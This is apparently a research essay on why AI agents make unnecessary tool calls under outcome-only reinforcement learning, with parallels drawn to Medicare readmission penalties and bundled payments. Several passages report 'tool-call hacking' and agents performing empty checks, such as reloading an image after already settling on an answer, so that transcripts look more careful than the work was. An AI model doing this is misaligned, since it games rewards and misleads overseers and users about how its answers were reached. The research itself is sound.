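Each P is the chance that the agent eventually solves the task from that point. A search that finds only the correct spelling of a name therefore has positive marginal utility, because it makes later success more likely even though it would not change an immediate answer. Tool efficiency is the share of calls with positive marginal utility. It ignores cost, so a call counts as useful even if it adds less than it costs.

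The direct way to estimate these chances is to let the agent finish the task many times from each point. Even with 100 completions per point, each estimate has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and an attempt with ten calls would need 1,100 completions. Iskandar and Gamez, who work at the software company Foam, used less computation by having another language model judge whether each call had helped.

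The researchers tested it on 25 software-repair tasks. The agents could consult error logs, the developers' chat and an issue tracker. The judge rated 62% of the log calls as useful, compared with 14% of chat calls and 24% of tracker calls. To check these ratings, the researchers removed tools and reran the tasks.

| Tools available | Tasks solved, GPT-5.3-Codex | Calls to these tools | Tasks solved, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Calls to these tools |
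|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tracker | 8 of 25 | 204 | 9 of 25 | 104 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 87 | 9 of 25 | 43 |
| None of the three | 6 of 25 | 0 | 5 of 25 | 0 |

Without the chat and the tracker, both agents made less than half as many calls and solved at least as many tasks. Removing the logs as well made both agents perform worse. With only 25 tasks, a difference of three or four could be luck, though a second run gave consistent results.

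The check supports the judge's ratings of whole tools more than its ratings of single calls. The judge rated 26 tracker calls as useful, but the agents did no worse when they had neither the tracker nor the chat. The researchers also scored each tool by subtracting its unhelpful calls from its helpful ones, which ignores how much each call helped. A tool with one decisive call and ten unhelpful ones would get a negative score.

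### Changing what the tool returned

Another test is to keep the call but change its result. If the agent reasons the same way whatever the tool returns, the result contributed nothing.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed this test for search agents in *Proof-of-Use*. They define "tool-call hacking" as earning high reward through correctly formatted calls and right answers while the reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. One sign is overuse of a single tool. When they trained an existing search agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages.

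One training method requires the agent to state after each result whether the result was helpful, and to cite the passages it used. If the agent says yes, the software replaces the cited passages with text on another subject and measures how the probability of a "yes" changes. An agent that relied on those passages should become less sure. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward is 0.7. If the agent says no, the software inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability of a "yes". A separate reward depends on whether the cited passages support the final answer.

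In a more drastic test, Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's output with the single word "content". In the example they print, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. The agent trained with their method marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. They report a consistent contrast across questions but don't give a rate.

A tool call is wasted if the agent ignores the result, but not necessarily if the agent's answer stays the same. A search that confirms an answer is worth making if the agent had good reason to doubt that answer. Judging whether it did requires comparing, across many questions, how often the tool confirmed the agent's answer with how often it corrected a mistake.

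### Two audits of agents that use images

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, made that comparison for two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to edit images or do calculations. They ran each agent normally and then with an instruction not to use tools. They also trained a separate model with no exposure to tool calls. At least one of these two alternatives solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 had solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme had.

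Those percentages make the alternatives look somewhat better than they are, because the alternatives had two chances to solve each problem. A stricter comparison is to run the same agent without its tools on only the problems where it had chosen to use them.

| Result with tools, compared with the same agent without them | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both times | 29.0% | 20.3% |
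| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

By this comparison, DeepEyesV2 could solve 85% of the problems it solved with tools without them, and Thyme could solve 94%. The tools also introduced about as many errors as they corrected, so the confirming calls can't be justified as a precaution on average. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance. The tools did help on certain tests, such as a set of questions about charts, where DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with tools and 83.3% without them.

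*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that can zoom in on part of a picture. In one experiment, every request for a close-up returned a crop of the same shape from a random place in the picture. On V\*, the test of fine visual detail, DeepEyes (the predecessor of DeepEyesV2) scored 83.3% with the right crops and 83.8% with the random ones, so it was hardly using the crops. Another model, Mini-o3, fell from 87.8% to 23.6%.

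Mini-o3 clearly looked at its crops, but its response to bad ones resembled a medical cascade. It often detected that a crop didn't match its request and requested another, and it reached the limit on calls in 85% of attempts. Many of these ended without an answer. Accuracy remained well below normal even when the researchers forced the model to answer at the limit.

The researchers also replaced one crop at a time, leaving everything before it unchanged, and measured the model's probability for the right option minus its probability for the strongest wrong one. For DeepEyes, this gap grew by 0.41 on average after a real crop and by 0.36 after a random one. The content of the crop therefore accounted for only 0.05, and the rest came from having made a call at all. Anyone who only compared the model before and after a real crop would have credited the tool with the whole 0.41. When the software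 forces an answer in the middle of the model's reasoning, that answer may also be worse than the one the model would have reached without a tool.

Wang, Peng and colleagues used these measurements to sort the attempts on V\*. They called an attempt calibrated if the model was not already nearly certain of the right answer, at least one crop made that answer more likely, and the model stopped in time. The table compares the gain from calibrated attempts with the gain from tools overall.

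| Model | Share of attempts that were calibrated | Gain in accuracy from tools, all attempts | Part of the gain from calibrated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 8% | 0.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% | 4.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21% | 6.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Mini-o3 | 45% | 5.5 points | 3.3 points |

Most of the gain came from the minority of attempts classed as calibrated. This is partly true by definition, because an attempt counted as calibrated only if a crop had moved the model towards the right answer. The small size of that group is more informative. In 35% to 73% of attempts, the model called the tool when it was already nearly certain or when no crop made a noticeable difference.

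Both audits tested open models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the second covered only cropping and zooming. Larger models may be better at selecting tool calls, and a search for facts that weren't in a model's training data is less likely to be redundant than cropping or zooming an image the model already has.

### What the extra steps cost

The most obvious harms of an unnecessary step are expense and delay. On V\*, the agent that Feng and colleagues trained took 2.3 seconds per question, while five similar agents took 2.8 to 3.6 seconds and were less accurate. They attribute the difference to fewer rounds of tool use. The amount of text an agent writes can be a poor guide to expense and delay. DeepEyesV2 wrote only 8% more with tools than without, but that figure excludes what the tools returned.

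Each returned result adds to the computation needed for every later step, because the model processes the whole text so far each time. Suppose a question takes up 1,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000. An agent that makes three calls and then answers processes 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 tokens, for a total of 16,000. With seven calls the total is 64,000, so little more than twice as many calls require four times as much processing. Software can save some of this work by storing earlier calculations, but the old results still draw some of the model's attention away from the rest of the text.

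Irrelevant results can also lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues gave DeepResearcher an extra tool unrelated to the biomedical questions it was answering. Its score fell from 38.9 to 31.8 on one set of questions and from 42.1 to 37.6 on another. Their own agent lost only 1.7 and 0.4 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of distracting text on DeepResearcher from that of wasted turns. Not every useless call does this much damage, since the software agents solved about as many tasks with the chat and tracker as without them.

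A less visible harm is that the record can look more careful than the work was. In one of Guo, Yu and colleagues' examples, an agent asked to identify the material of a glove in a photograph writes code that merely reloads the same picture, and then answers. Wang, Peng and colleagues examined the attempts in which the model was already nearly certain or the crops made no difference. In about 58% of them, the model had settled on the final answer in its reasoning before calling the tool, compared with about 28% of calibrated attempts. Someone reading the transcript would see the agent zoom in, look and conclude, and might trust the answer more because of a check that could not have changed it.

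An outside tester who controls an agent's tools can look for such empty checks by removing a tool or blanking its results. Measuring the effect of a single crop is harder because it requires the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't release for their commercial models.

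## Does rewarding only the outcome remove unnecessary steps?

Rewarding only the outcome removes the incentive to add unnecessary steps, but it gives an agent no reason to avoid them. If steps carry no penalty, an agent can take twice as many as it needs and earn the same reward. We should therefore expect outcome-based reward to remove only some unnecessary steps, which is roughly what researchers have found.

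There is still a good case for rewarding only the outcome. Without a bonus, the agent no longer gains from harmful steps, so in the earlier worked example it makes four searches instead of seven. The designer also doesn't need to know in advance which steps are useful. A list of approved steps can be incomplete, and a judge can overlook repetition. An agent rewarded for results can use a method that nobody listed.

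Some evidence suggests that rewarding only the outcome removes unnecessary steps. The video-editing agent made less than a third as many calls under outcome-only reward as under a fixed process reward. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) examines models that learned to crop and zoom into images while being rewarded only for correct answers. Training reduced the harm from tool calls more reliably than it taught the models to use tools to correct their mistakes. Outcome reward therefore seems to weed out harmful calls, but it is much less effective against calls that neither help nor hurt.

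### Why free steps survive

Outcome-only training ignores the cost of each step. As Zeng, You and colleagues explain in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a tool call that raises the chance of success by even one in ten thousand therefore increases the agent's expected reward, however much the call costs the developer.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) points out that a tool call that adds nothing carries no penalty as long as the final answer is right. Training reinforces such calls in successful attempts and discourages them in failed ones, so if they are equally common in both, the adjustments roughly cancel out. But if attempts with more calls succeed more often, training reinforces the useless calls along with the useful ones. Suppose two attempts at a question make three searches each and succeed, while two others answer from memory and fail. All six searches get an advantage of 1, even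 if one search per attempt would have been enough.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that the method assigns credit more precisely than this when attempts begin with identical text. Each step in a shared beginning in effect receives the average result of all the attempts that share it. If three attempts open with the same search and only one succeeds, that search gets credit for a success rate of one third. They found that attempts at mathematics problems often shared beginnings. But once the attempts diverge, each step gets the result of its own attempt, and an agent's later, more doubtful searches probably come after that point.

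Unnecessary steps are also hard to learn about from outcomes because they aren't errors. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge other models' work and rewarded only the final verdict. The models also got better at finding the first wrong step, but they improved less on agents' tasks (2.5 to 5.4 percentage points) than in mathematics. The paper attributes this to agents often failing through a missing action or unproductive exploration, which leaves no clearly wrong step to find.

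In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on outcomes alone and found that it developed a habit of searching unnecessarily. By training step 50, almost every attempt included a search. The share of searches made after the agent had already found enough evidence kept rising, to about 50%. Meanwhile, the agent needed to search less, as the proportion of questions it could answer without a search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

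### Calling a tool for questions the model can already answer

Zeng and colleagues published the most detailed study of this problem in April 2026. They tested 16 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if the model got it right in at least four of its eight attempts, and as complex otherwise. The researchers then let each model decide whether to use a Python interpreter, which runs code.

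| Models | Simple problems: accuracy without and with the tool | Calls per simple problem | Complex problems: accuracy without and with the tool | Calls per complex problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models of the time | 93.2% → 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% → 46.0% | 0.58 |
| Four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.2% → 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% → 29.1% | 1.57 |
| Six other open models | 95.8% → 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% → 15.6% | 0.93 |

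The models called the tool almost as often on simple problems as on complex ones. On the simple problems, average accuracy fell by 3.29 points in the models trained to use tools, 6.80 in the leading models and 14.48 in the other open models.

The needless tool calls are well documented, but the accuracy figures probably overstate the harm. The researchers used the same eight attempts to select the simple problems and to score the model without tools, so lucky runs inflated that score. For example, a problem counts as simple only if the model solves it in at least four of the eight attempts. If the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its average score when the problem qualifies is 61%. The score with the tool came from later attempts, so the selection did not inflate it.

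Chance can't explain the largest drops in accuracy, such as 49 points for one small Llama model. But that model and another Llama account for most of the 14.48-point average drop, and the four Qwen models in the same group lost only 2.5 points on average. The calls may not have caused all of the harm, since the group that made the most calls lost the least accuracy. GPT-5.2 made only one call per ten simple problems, yet its accuracy fell by 4.3 points. If calls were the only cause, more than 40% of them would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. It seems likelier that offering the tool changed how the model answered.

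In a second test, none of the available tools were relevant to the question, so the right response was to call none of them. The leading models did this 80.2% of the time and the open models 62.5%.

To find out whether outcome-only reward was responsible, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, the number of rounds of tool calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 in the 7-billion-parameter model. This increase doesn't prove that the extra rounds were wasted, since these problems are hard and code often helps.

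The better evidence comes from training that penalized tool calls. The researchers continued training two models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and deducted 0.05 for each call in a correct attempt. A right answer still earned 0.2 after 16 calls, the maximum, so it always scored higher than a wrong one. If a model has an 80% chance of being right without the tool, a first call raises its expected reward only if it adds more than about 2 percentage points to that chance. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of calls in brackets.

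| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, outcome only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7 billion parameters, with the charge | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32 billion parameters, outcome only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32 billion parameters, with the charge | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

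Zeng and colleagues report that the penalty reduced calls by 66.7% in the smaller model and 60.7% in the larger one. Average accuracy fell by about one point in the smaller model and rose slightly in the larger. The smaller model's loss on AIME 2024 was about one problem in 30, which could be chance or mild underuse. These results suggest that well over half of the calls produced by outcome-only training were unnecessary.

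Calls fell most steeply on the easy problems. GRPO's normalisation may have contributed, because it makes a small penalty as strong as a large one on problems that the model always gets right. Penalties don't always work this well. When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed one, training collapsed.

Zeng and colleagues offer a second explanation for overuse: models misjudge what they know. They had models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools and used the share of right answers to measure the model's knowledge. Tool calls did not fall as knowledge rose. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls on average even for problems it solved more than 90% of the time, and often made none for problems it almost always got wrong. The researchers then trained models on pairs of solutions to the same problem to prefer the one with fewer calls. Calls fell by 82.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model and by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B,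 and both became slightly more accurate.

The explanation is plausible, and it would account for underuse as well as overuse. But a model that isn't penalized for calls has no incentive to base them on what it knows, so a flat number of calls doesn't show that it has misjudged anything. Training a model to prefer fewer calls would also reduce them whatever their cause. All of these experiments involved mathematics and a code interpreter, and Zeng and colleagues caution that search engines may be different.

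### Agents that search too little

Outcome-only training can also produce an agent that doesn't search enough. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters and rewarded only answers that exactly matched a reference. They looked for three faults: answering without searching, repeating an identical query, and sending an invalid query. About 23% of the smaller agent's attempts had at least one of these faults. It got 19.8% of those attempts right, compared with 52.0% of the others. The larger agent got 17.4% of its faulty attempts right, compared with 56.9% of the others. The faults may not have caused the whole gap, because hard questions could produce both more faults and more wrong answers.

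A better score also doesn't mean the agent has become better at searching. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) found that an agent's query recall (how well its queries find the relevant material) fell by 4.5 points after training with Search-R1, a well-known outcome-only method.

The same kind of reward led Tang's agent to search on nearly every question but left Wang and Wei's agent skipping searches. The most likely reason is that outcome reward reinforces whatever already works. If a model's early searches tend to help, it gets into the habit of searching. If its first queries are poor, it may earn more reward by answering from memory or guessing, and it then gets little practice at searching. *ToolVision* (2026) says that outcome-only rewards suppress exploration of visual tools.

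*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two agents that were rewarded only for accuracy in their final training. One had first been trained with a reward for tool use, and it made about three to five tool calls per question, while the other stayed near one. The accuracy reward alone therefore could not have determined the number of calls, which also depended on the earlier training.

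### Is outcome reward enough for long tasks?

Many researchers believe that outcome-only training stalls on long tasks because success is too rare to learn from. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that the usual problem is too few attempts. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If each of *n* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of a mixed group is

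1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an agent succeeds at a hard task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of including both successes and failures, while a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

They tested this on AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent writes code to operate everyday apps and gets credit only if the final state passes every check. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks, with 32 attempts at each task in every round. The trained agent completed an average of 83.2% of the standard test tasks, up from 32.4% before training. In February 2026, it topped the public leaderboard. In a software-repair test, the same approach raised another model's success rate from 31.3% to 47.9%.

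Pu and colleagues then changed one part of the AppWorld training at a time. Using groups of eight lowered the score by 16.4 points, although that version also had only a quarter as many attempts to learn from. Giving partial credit for each check passed lowered it by only 1.8 points. They ran each variant only once, so small differences mean little.

This is good evidence that a reward for results can be enough to teach a long task, but weak evidence about whether it removes unnecessary steps. The study measured tasks completed, and nothing in the reward discouraged extra steps. Many of the extra steps were evidently useful, since raising the limits on turns and text after training increased success on the harder test set from 54.6% to 66.1%. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks in each of 90 rounds, or about 259,000 attempts in total.

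*FALCA* (2026), published a month later, describes how outcome reward fell short in training an agent for long web searches. About 66% of the groups of attempts gave no signal because every attempt in the group received the same reward. Adding credit for individual turns and segments raised the average score from 61.2 to 64.7, and the agent also searched more. Larger groups might have helped too, but it isn't clear that they would have been cheaper. This result is compatible with the earlier one if outcome reward is enough only for developers who can afford enough attempts and can reliably check success.

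### Paying hospitals for results

Medicare normally pays a hospital again when a patient returns, so a hasty discharge can earn it a second payment. Since October 2012, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has penalised hospitals whose patients return within 30 days more often than expected. The program first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* explains that the penalty reduces the payment for every discharge in the year, whatever the condition, by up to 3%. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026* reports that, in preliminary figures for fiscal 2026, 70% of hospitals lost less than 1%, 8% lost more and 22% lost nothing.

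The incentive per patient is much stronger. According to Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?*, one readmission can cost a hospital five to six times what Medicare pays for an average stay.

MedPAC reports that the readmission rate for all conditions fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016, before any adjustment for how sick the patients were. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that faced different risks of a penalty and attributed two-thirds of the fall to the programme. Better care accounted for about half of the fall, and the rest came from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Some of the patients they did not admit may not have needed a bed, in which case the penalty did remove unnecessary care. Others may have needed one, but the readmission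 rate falls in both cases.

Some of the apparent success came from a change in record-keeping. Medicare judges hospitals on readmission rates adjusted for the illnesses recorded in patients' insurance claims. Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, noticed that around January 2011 Medicare began accepting up to 25 diagnoses on a claim instead of nine or ten. Hospitals immediately recorded more diagnoses, which made their patients look sicker and lowered their adjusted readmission rates. Counting only the first nine diagnoses made the extra decline after the programme's announcement 48% smaller. The remaining extra decline was no larger than the decline among patients and hospitals that the programme didn't cover, once the researchers allowed for different starting rates. They conclude that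 the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

MedPAC accepts that coding explains part of the adjusted decline but maintains that the programme worked, because the unadjusted rate fell while patients were probably becoming sicker. However, *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found that readmissions fell no faster at hospitals with a larger share of Medicare patients, even though those hospitals had more at stake. The penalties probably had a modest effect.

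Researchers also disagree about whether the penalties increased deaths. A study by Wadhera and colleagues linked the programme to more deaths after discharge among patients with heart failure or pneumonia. Gupta, who wrote the Penn LDI article and is a party to the dispute, points out that the increase disappeared when Wadhera's team also counted deaths in hospital. Gupta's own study found fewer deaths after heart attacks and no meaningful change for heart failure or pneumonia. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* found that deaths after discharge for pneumonia were already rising before the programme and did not rise faster afterwards.

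The evidence of harm is harder to dismiss for heart failure. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found that the death rate among white patients with heart failure was 0.67 percentage points higher than projected, with no significant excess among black patients. Overall, the evidence doesn't establish that the penalties killed patients, but it doesn't rule out some harm.

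Other schemes have had mixed results. Medicare also withholds part of hospitals' payments and returns it according to their performance on measures that include deaths within 30 days. The Incidental Economist's *Pay for performance worked this time, right?* discusses a study in the *BMJ* that found no evidence that this lowered mortality.

Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework, which began in 2004, ties part of general practices' income to a long list of targets. Despite the name, many targets reward actions, such as recording a patient's blood pressure. Stephen Campbell and colleagues found in 2009 that care for asthma and diabetes in England improved faster at first, but progress then slowed. Unrewarded aspects of care got worse for patients with asthma or heart disease, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict.

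Accountable care organisations still charge for each step, but they come closer to being rewarded for results. These groups of doctors and hospitals keep part of the savings if their patients' care costs less than a target and meets quality standards. Aaron Schwartz and colleagues found in 2015 that in the first year of one Medicare programme, these organisations' patients received about 2% fewer low-value services, relative to the trend for other patients. Studies cited by Schoenfeld and colleagues found no reduction in low-value operations such as trimming knee cartilage, and no change in intensive spine surgery. One likely reason is that the savings go to the organisation, while the surgeon often still earns a fee for operating.

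### Difficult cases, luck and bad grading

Without risk adjustment, payment by results would penalise anyone who takes on difficult cases. *Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* describes how Medicare predicts a patient's risk from diagnoses in the current stay and the previous 12 months. Medicare leaves out diagnoses from the current stay that might be complications of the treatment, because otherwise a hospital could lower its adjusted rate by harming patients.

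The adjustment misses a lot. Critics quoted in *What is the impact of a clinically related readmission measure on the assessment of hospital performance?* complain that hospitals with sicker and poorer patients pay more than their share of the penalties. The programme has also left out patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans whose members tend to be healthier in ways the adjustment doesn't capture. A hospital where many patients have joined these plans is therefore judged on the sicker ones who remain. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration*, a study of 3,203 hospitals, found more excess readmissions where the plans were common. Michigan Medicine's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, study finds* puts the resulting misallocation at nearly $300 million a year. CMS planned to start including these patients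 in 2027, according to Advisory Board (2025).

GRPO largely avoids this problem because it compares attempts at the same task, so difficulty affects them all equally. Hospitals can't be compared this way because they treat different patients. But comparing attempts is useless if they all fail, which gives developers a reason to avoid hard tasks, much as hospitals have a reason to avoid risky patients. Pu and colleagues note that an earlier AppWorld project dropped the hardest tasks from training because they seemed to do harm. When Pu and colleagues dropped the hardest tasks while training with 32 attempts per task, their agent's score fell by 6.0 points, so the hard tasks were valuable once the agent had enough attempts at them.

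Luck affects measured outcomes most when there are few cases. A hospital that treats 360 patients for heart failure, about the average in the Medicare Advantage study, and has a true readmission rate of 21% could easily record a rate between 17% and 25% by chance. Partly for this reason, MedPAC wants to replace the readmission rates for single conditions with one rate for all conditions. Chance also makes penalties look more effective than they are, because a hospital penalised after an unlucky period will usually improve anyway.

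In AI training, a lucky success can have a disproportionate influence. If one attempt in eight succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and each failure only −0.38. If the successful attempt made five pointless searches and then guessed correctly, each of those searches also gets an advantage of 2.65.

Grading errors also distort the credit. An exact-match grader, like the one Wang and Wei used, gives no reward for a correct answer worded differently, and so discourages the searches that found it. On AppWorld, a server crash could look like a failed attempt. Before scoring, Pu and colleagues removed crashes caused by their own servers but kept those the agent had caused, for instance by using up its memory, because those were real failures.

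## Does a fixed payment or budget for the whole task work better?

Fixed payments and budgets usually reduce unnecessary steps. In medicine the savings have been modest, with little measurable harm to patients. In AI agents, budgets and charges have often halved the number of tool calls without lowering accuracy. However, some agents lost accuracy, and two stopped using their tools almost entirely. A budget seems to work best when its size depends on how hard the task is.

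### How a fixed payment reverses the incentive

A bundled payment removes the bonus from the earlier inequality and makes the provider pay the full cost of each step, *k*. The provider therefore gains from a step only if *w*·Δp > *k*, where *w* is its gain from success and Δp is the step's effect on the chance of success. A provider that gains less from the patient's recovery than the payer does will skip some steps that were worth taking.

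In the earlier example, a search agent that loses the full 0.02 per search and gets 1 for a correct answer stops after three searches, as the designer wants. If it got only 0.15 for a correct answer, it would stop after one search and have a 70% chance of success instead of 83%. A second search would raise that chance by 10 percentage points, which would add only 0.015 to its expected reward, less than the 0.02 the search would take away. AI developers can avoid this by choosing a large enough *w*, but Medicare can't decide how much a hospital cares about its patients.

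### Dialysis without drug fees

People with kidney failure are often anaemic, and dialysis centres treat the anaemia with injected drugs that stimulate red blood cell production. Before 2011, Medicare paid a fixed rate for each dialysis session and a separate amount for these drugs, so centres brought in more money by giving larger doses. In January 2011, Medicare included the drugs in the session rate, so centres had to cover the cost of every dose from that rate.

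GAO reported in 2012 that dialysis drug use was about 23% lower in 2011 than in 2007, mainly because centres used less of the anaemia drugs. Medicare had based the new rate on drug use in 2007, so the centres kept the difference. GAO estimated that a rate based on 2011 use would have saved Medicare $650 million to $880 million that year.

Safety concerns may also have lowered doses. Trials had linked high doses to strokes and other harm, and in June 2011 the US drug regulator advised more cautious dosing. However, *Epoetin Alfa and Outcomes in Dialysis amid Regulatory and Payment Reform* (Chertow and colleagues, 2016) found that doses began to fall abruptly in late 2010, before the regulator's advice but after the centres knew that the fees were about to end. This timing makes payment a more likely cause here than for the prostate cancer injections.

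Chertow and colleagues also compared patients' health in 2011 and 2012 with predictions based on data from 2005 to 2010. Deaths and heart attacks were about as common as predicted, and strokes, blood clots and heart failure were less common than predicted in 2012. Much of the earlier dosing was therefore probably unnecessary, although other changes in care may have contributed to the better results. Blood transfusions became somewhat more common, which suggests that some patients now got too little of the drugs.

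### One price for a joint replacement

The best evidence on bundled payments comes from Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement (CJR), which Medicare began in April 2016. Medicare chose metropolitan areas at random and required most hospitals in them to take part. It kept paying each provider's usual fees, then compared the total for the operation and the following 90 days with a target price. A hospital that came in below the target could earn a bonus, and from the second year a hospital that exceeded it had to repay money.

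*Two-Year Evaluation of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement* (Barnett et al., 2019) compared 75 areas assigned to bundled payments with 121 control areas. Spending on hospital and other institutional care fell by $812 more per episode, or 3.1%, in the bundled-payment areas than in the control areas. Most of this came from sending fewer patients to nursing and rehabilitation facilities after surgery. Complications did not change significantly. Medicare returned part of the saving to hospitals as bonuses, so its own gain was smaller than $812 per episode.

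Medicare's earlier Bundled Payments for Care Improvement (BPCI) was voluntary, and providers could choose which conditions to include. Dummit and colleagues (2016) found that payments for joint replacements fell by $1,166 more at participating hospitals than at similar non-participating ones. Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) found no significant saving for five medical conditions, including heart failure and pneumonia. Bundled payments may work better for joint replacement because it is a planned operation with a fairly standard recovery, and because hospitals had an obvious expense to cut.

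The hospitals that volunteer may also be the ones that expect to profit. CMS made CJR voluntary in about half of the areas after two years, which provided a good test of this. *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2022) found that hospitals were more likely to stay if they could earn more without changing their behaviour, or if they had changed a great deal under the mandatory rules. A voluntary bundle therefore attracts some providers that respond well to it, but also pays others for savings they didn't make.

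The Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM) began on 1 January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2030. CMS again made participation mandatory, this time for more than 700 hospitals. TEAM covers joint replacement, surgery for hip fractures, spinal fusion, heart bypass and major bowel surgery, and each episode ends 30 days after discharge. The first year is almost over, but TEAM's effect on spending is still unknown because hospitals could choose a first-year track with bonuses but no repayments, and CMS settles each year's accounts after the year ends.

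### What a bundle leaves open

The obvious danger of a fixed payment is too little care, and students in the Bonn experiment did undertreat the sickest patients under capitation. The joint-replacement results are more reassuring because complications didn't rise, but a patient who goes home too early may recover slowly and in pain without being counted as a complication.

A fixed price also gives hospitals a reason to avoid patients who are likely to cost more than the target. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the share of operations on high-risk patients. This is good evidence for the first two years of CJR, but hospitals have more reason to avoid these patients when they stand to lose more money.

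Bundled payments don't remove the incentive to treat more people, though Navathe and colleagues (2018) found no significant rise in joint replacements in the markets where hospitals joined BPCI. Even if the volume stays the same, a bundle does little to prevent operations that patients never needed. It makes a low-value knee operation cheaper, but the surgeon still earns a fee for it.

### Diagnostic systems that face a price for each test

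Some AI systems already have to consider the price of each medical test they order. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, which investigates simulated patients step by step, asking questions and ordering tests while the simulation adds up the estimated cost. MAI-DxO is a panel of simulated doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and weigh what each test is likely to reveal against its price.

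The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors scored 47%. Microsoft told reporters that the estimated cost of diagnosis was a half or a third that of existing systems.

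For the 2025 version, TechRepublic's *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* gives an average cost per case of $2,396 for MAI-DxO in one configuration and $2,963 for doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) reports that MAI-DxO was 80% accurate in that configuration. It also reports that MAI-DxO spent about 70% less than OpenAI's o3, the model it was built on, working alone, with about the same accuracy.

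So an AI system can be both cheaper and more accurate when something makes it consider the price. But the panel also differs from a single model in other ways that may explain part of the saving. MAI-DxO also receives the price only as information, since its developers didn't train it with a reward that fell with each test.

The journal cases are also limited because all of these patients had a real and unusual disease, whereas much low-value testing happens to people with little wrong with them. The simulation did not establish patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

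A count of steps is a poor measure of cost when some steps cost far more than others, as medical tests do. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for agents choosing among tools with different costs. The rule adds a tool only if the expected increase in success, divided by the tool's cost, is at least λ, the increase required per unit of cost. Suppose one tool adds 0.6 to expected success and costs 3, while another adds 0.4 and costs 1. If λ is 0.3, the rule rejects the first tool (0.2 per unit of cost) and accepts the second (0.4), although the first increases success more.

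In a simulated customer-service job, a trained version of this rule gave the agent access to an average of 4.4 tools instead of 7, and the agent completed about as many tasks. The software chooses the tools before the agent runs any of them. In principle, a doctor can do better by waiting for one result before ordering the next test.

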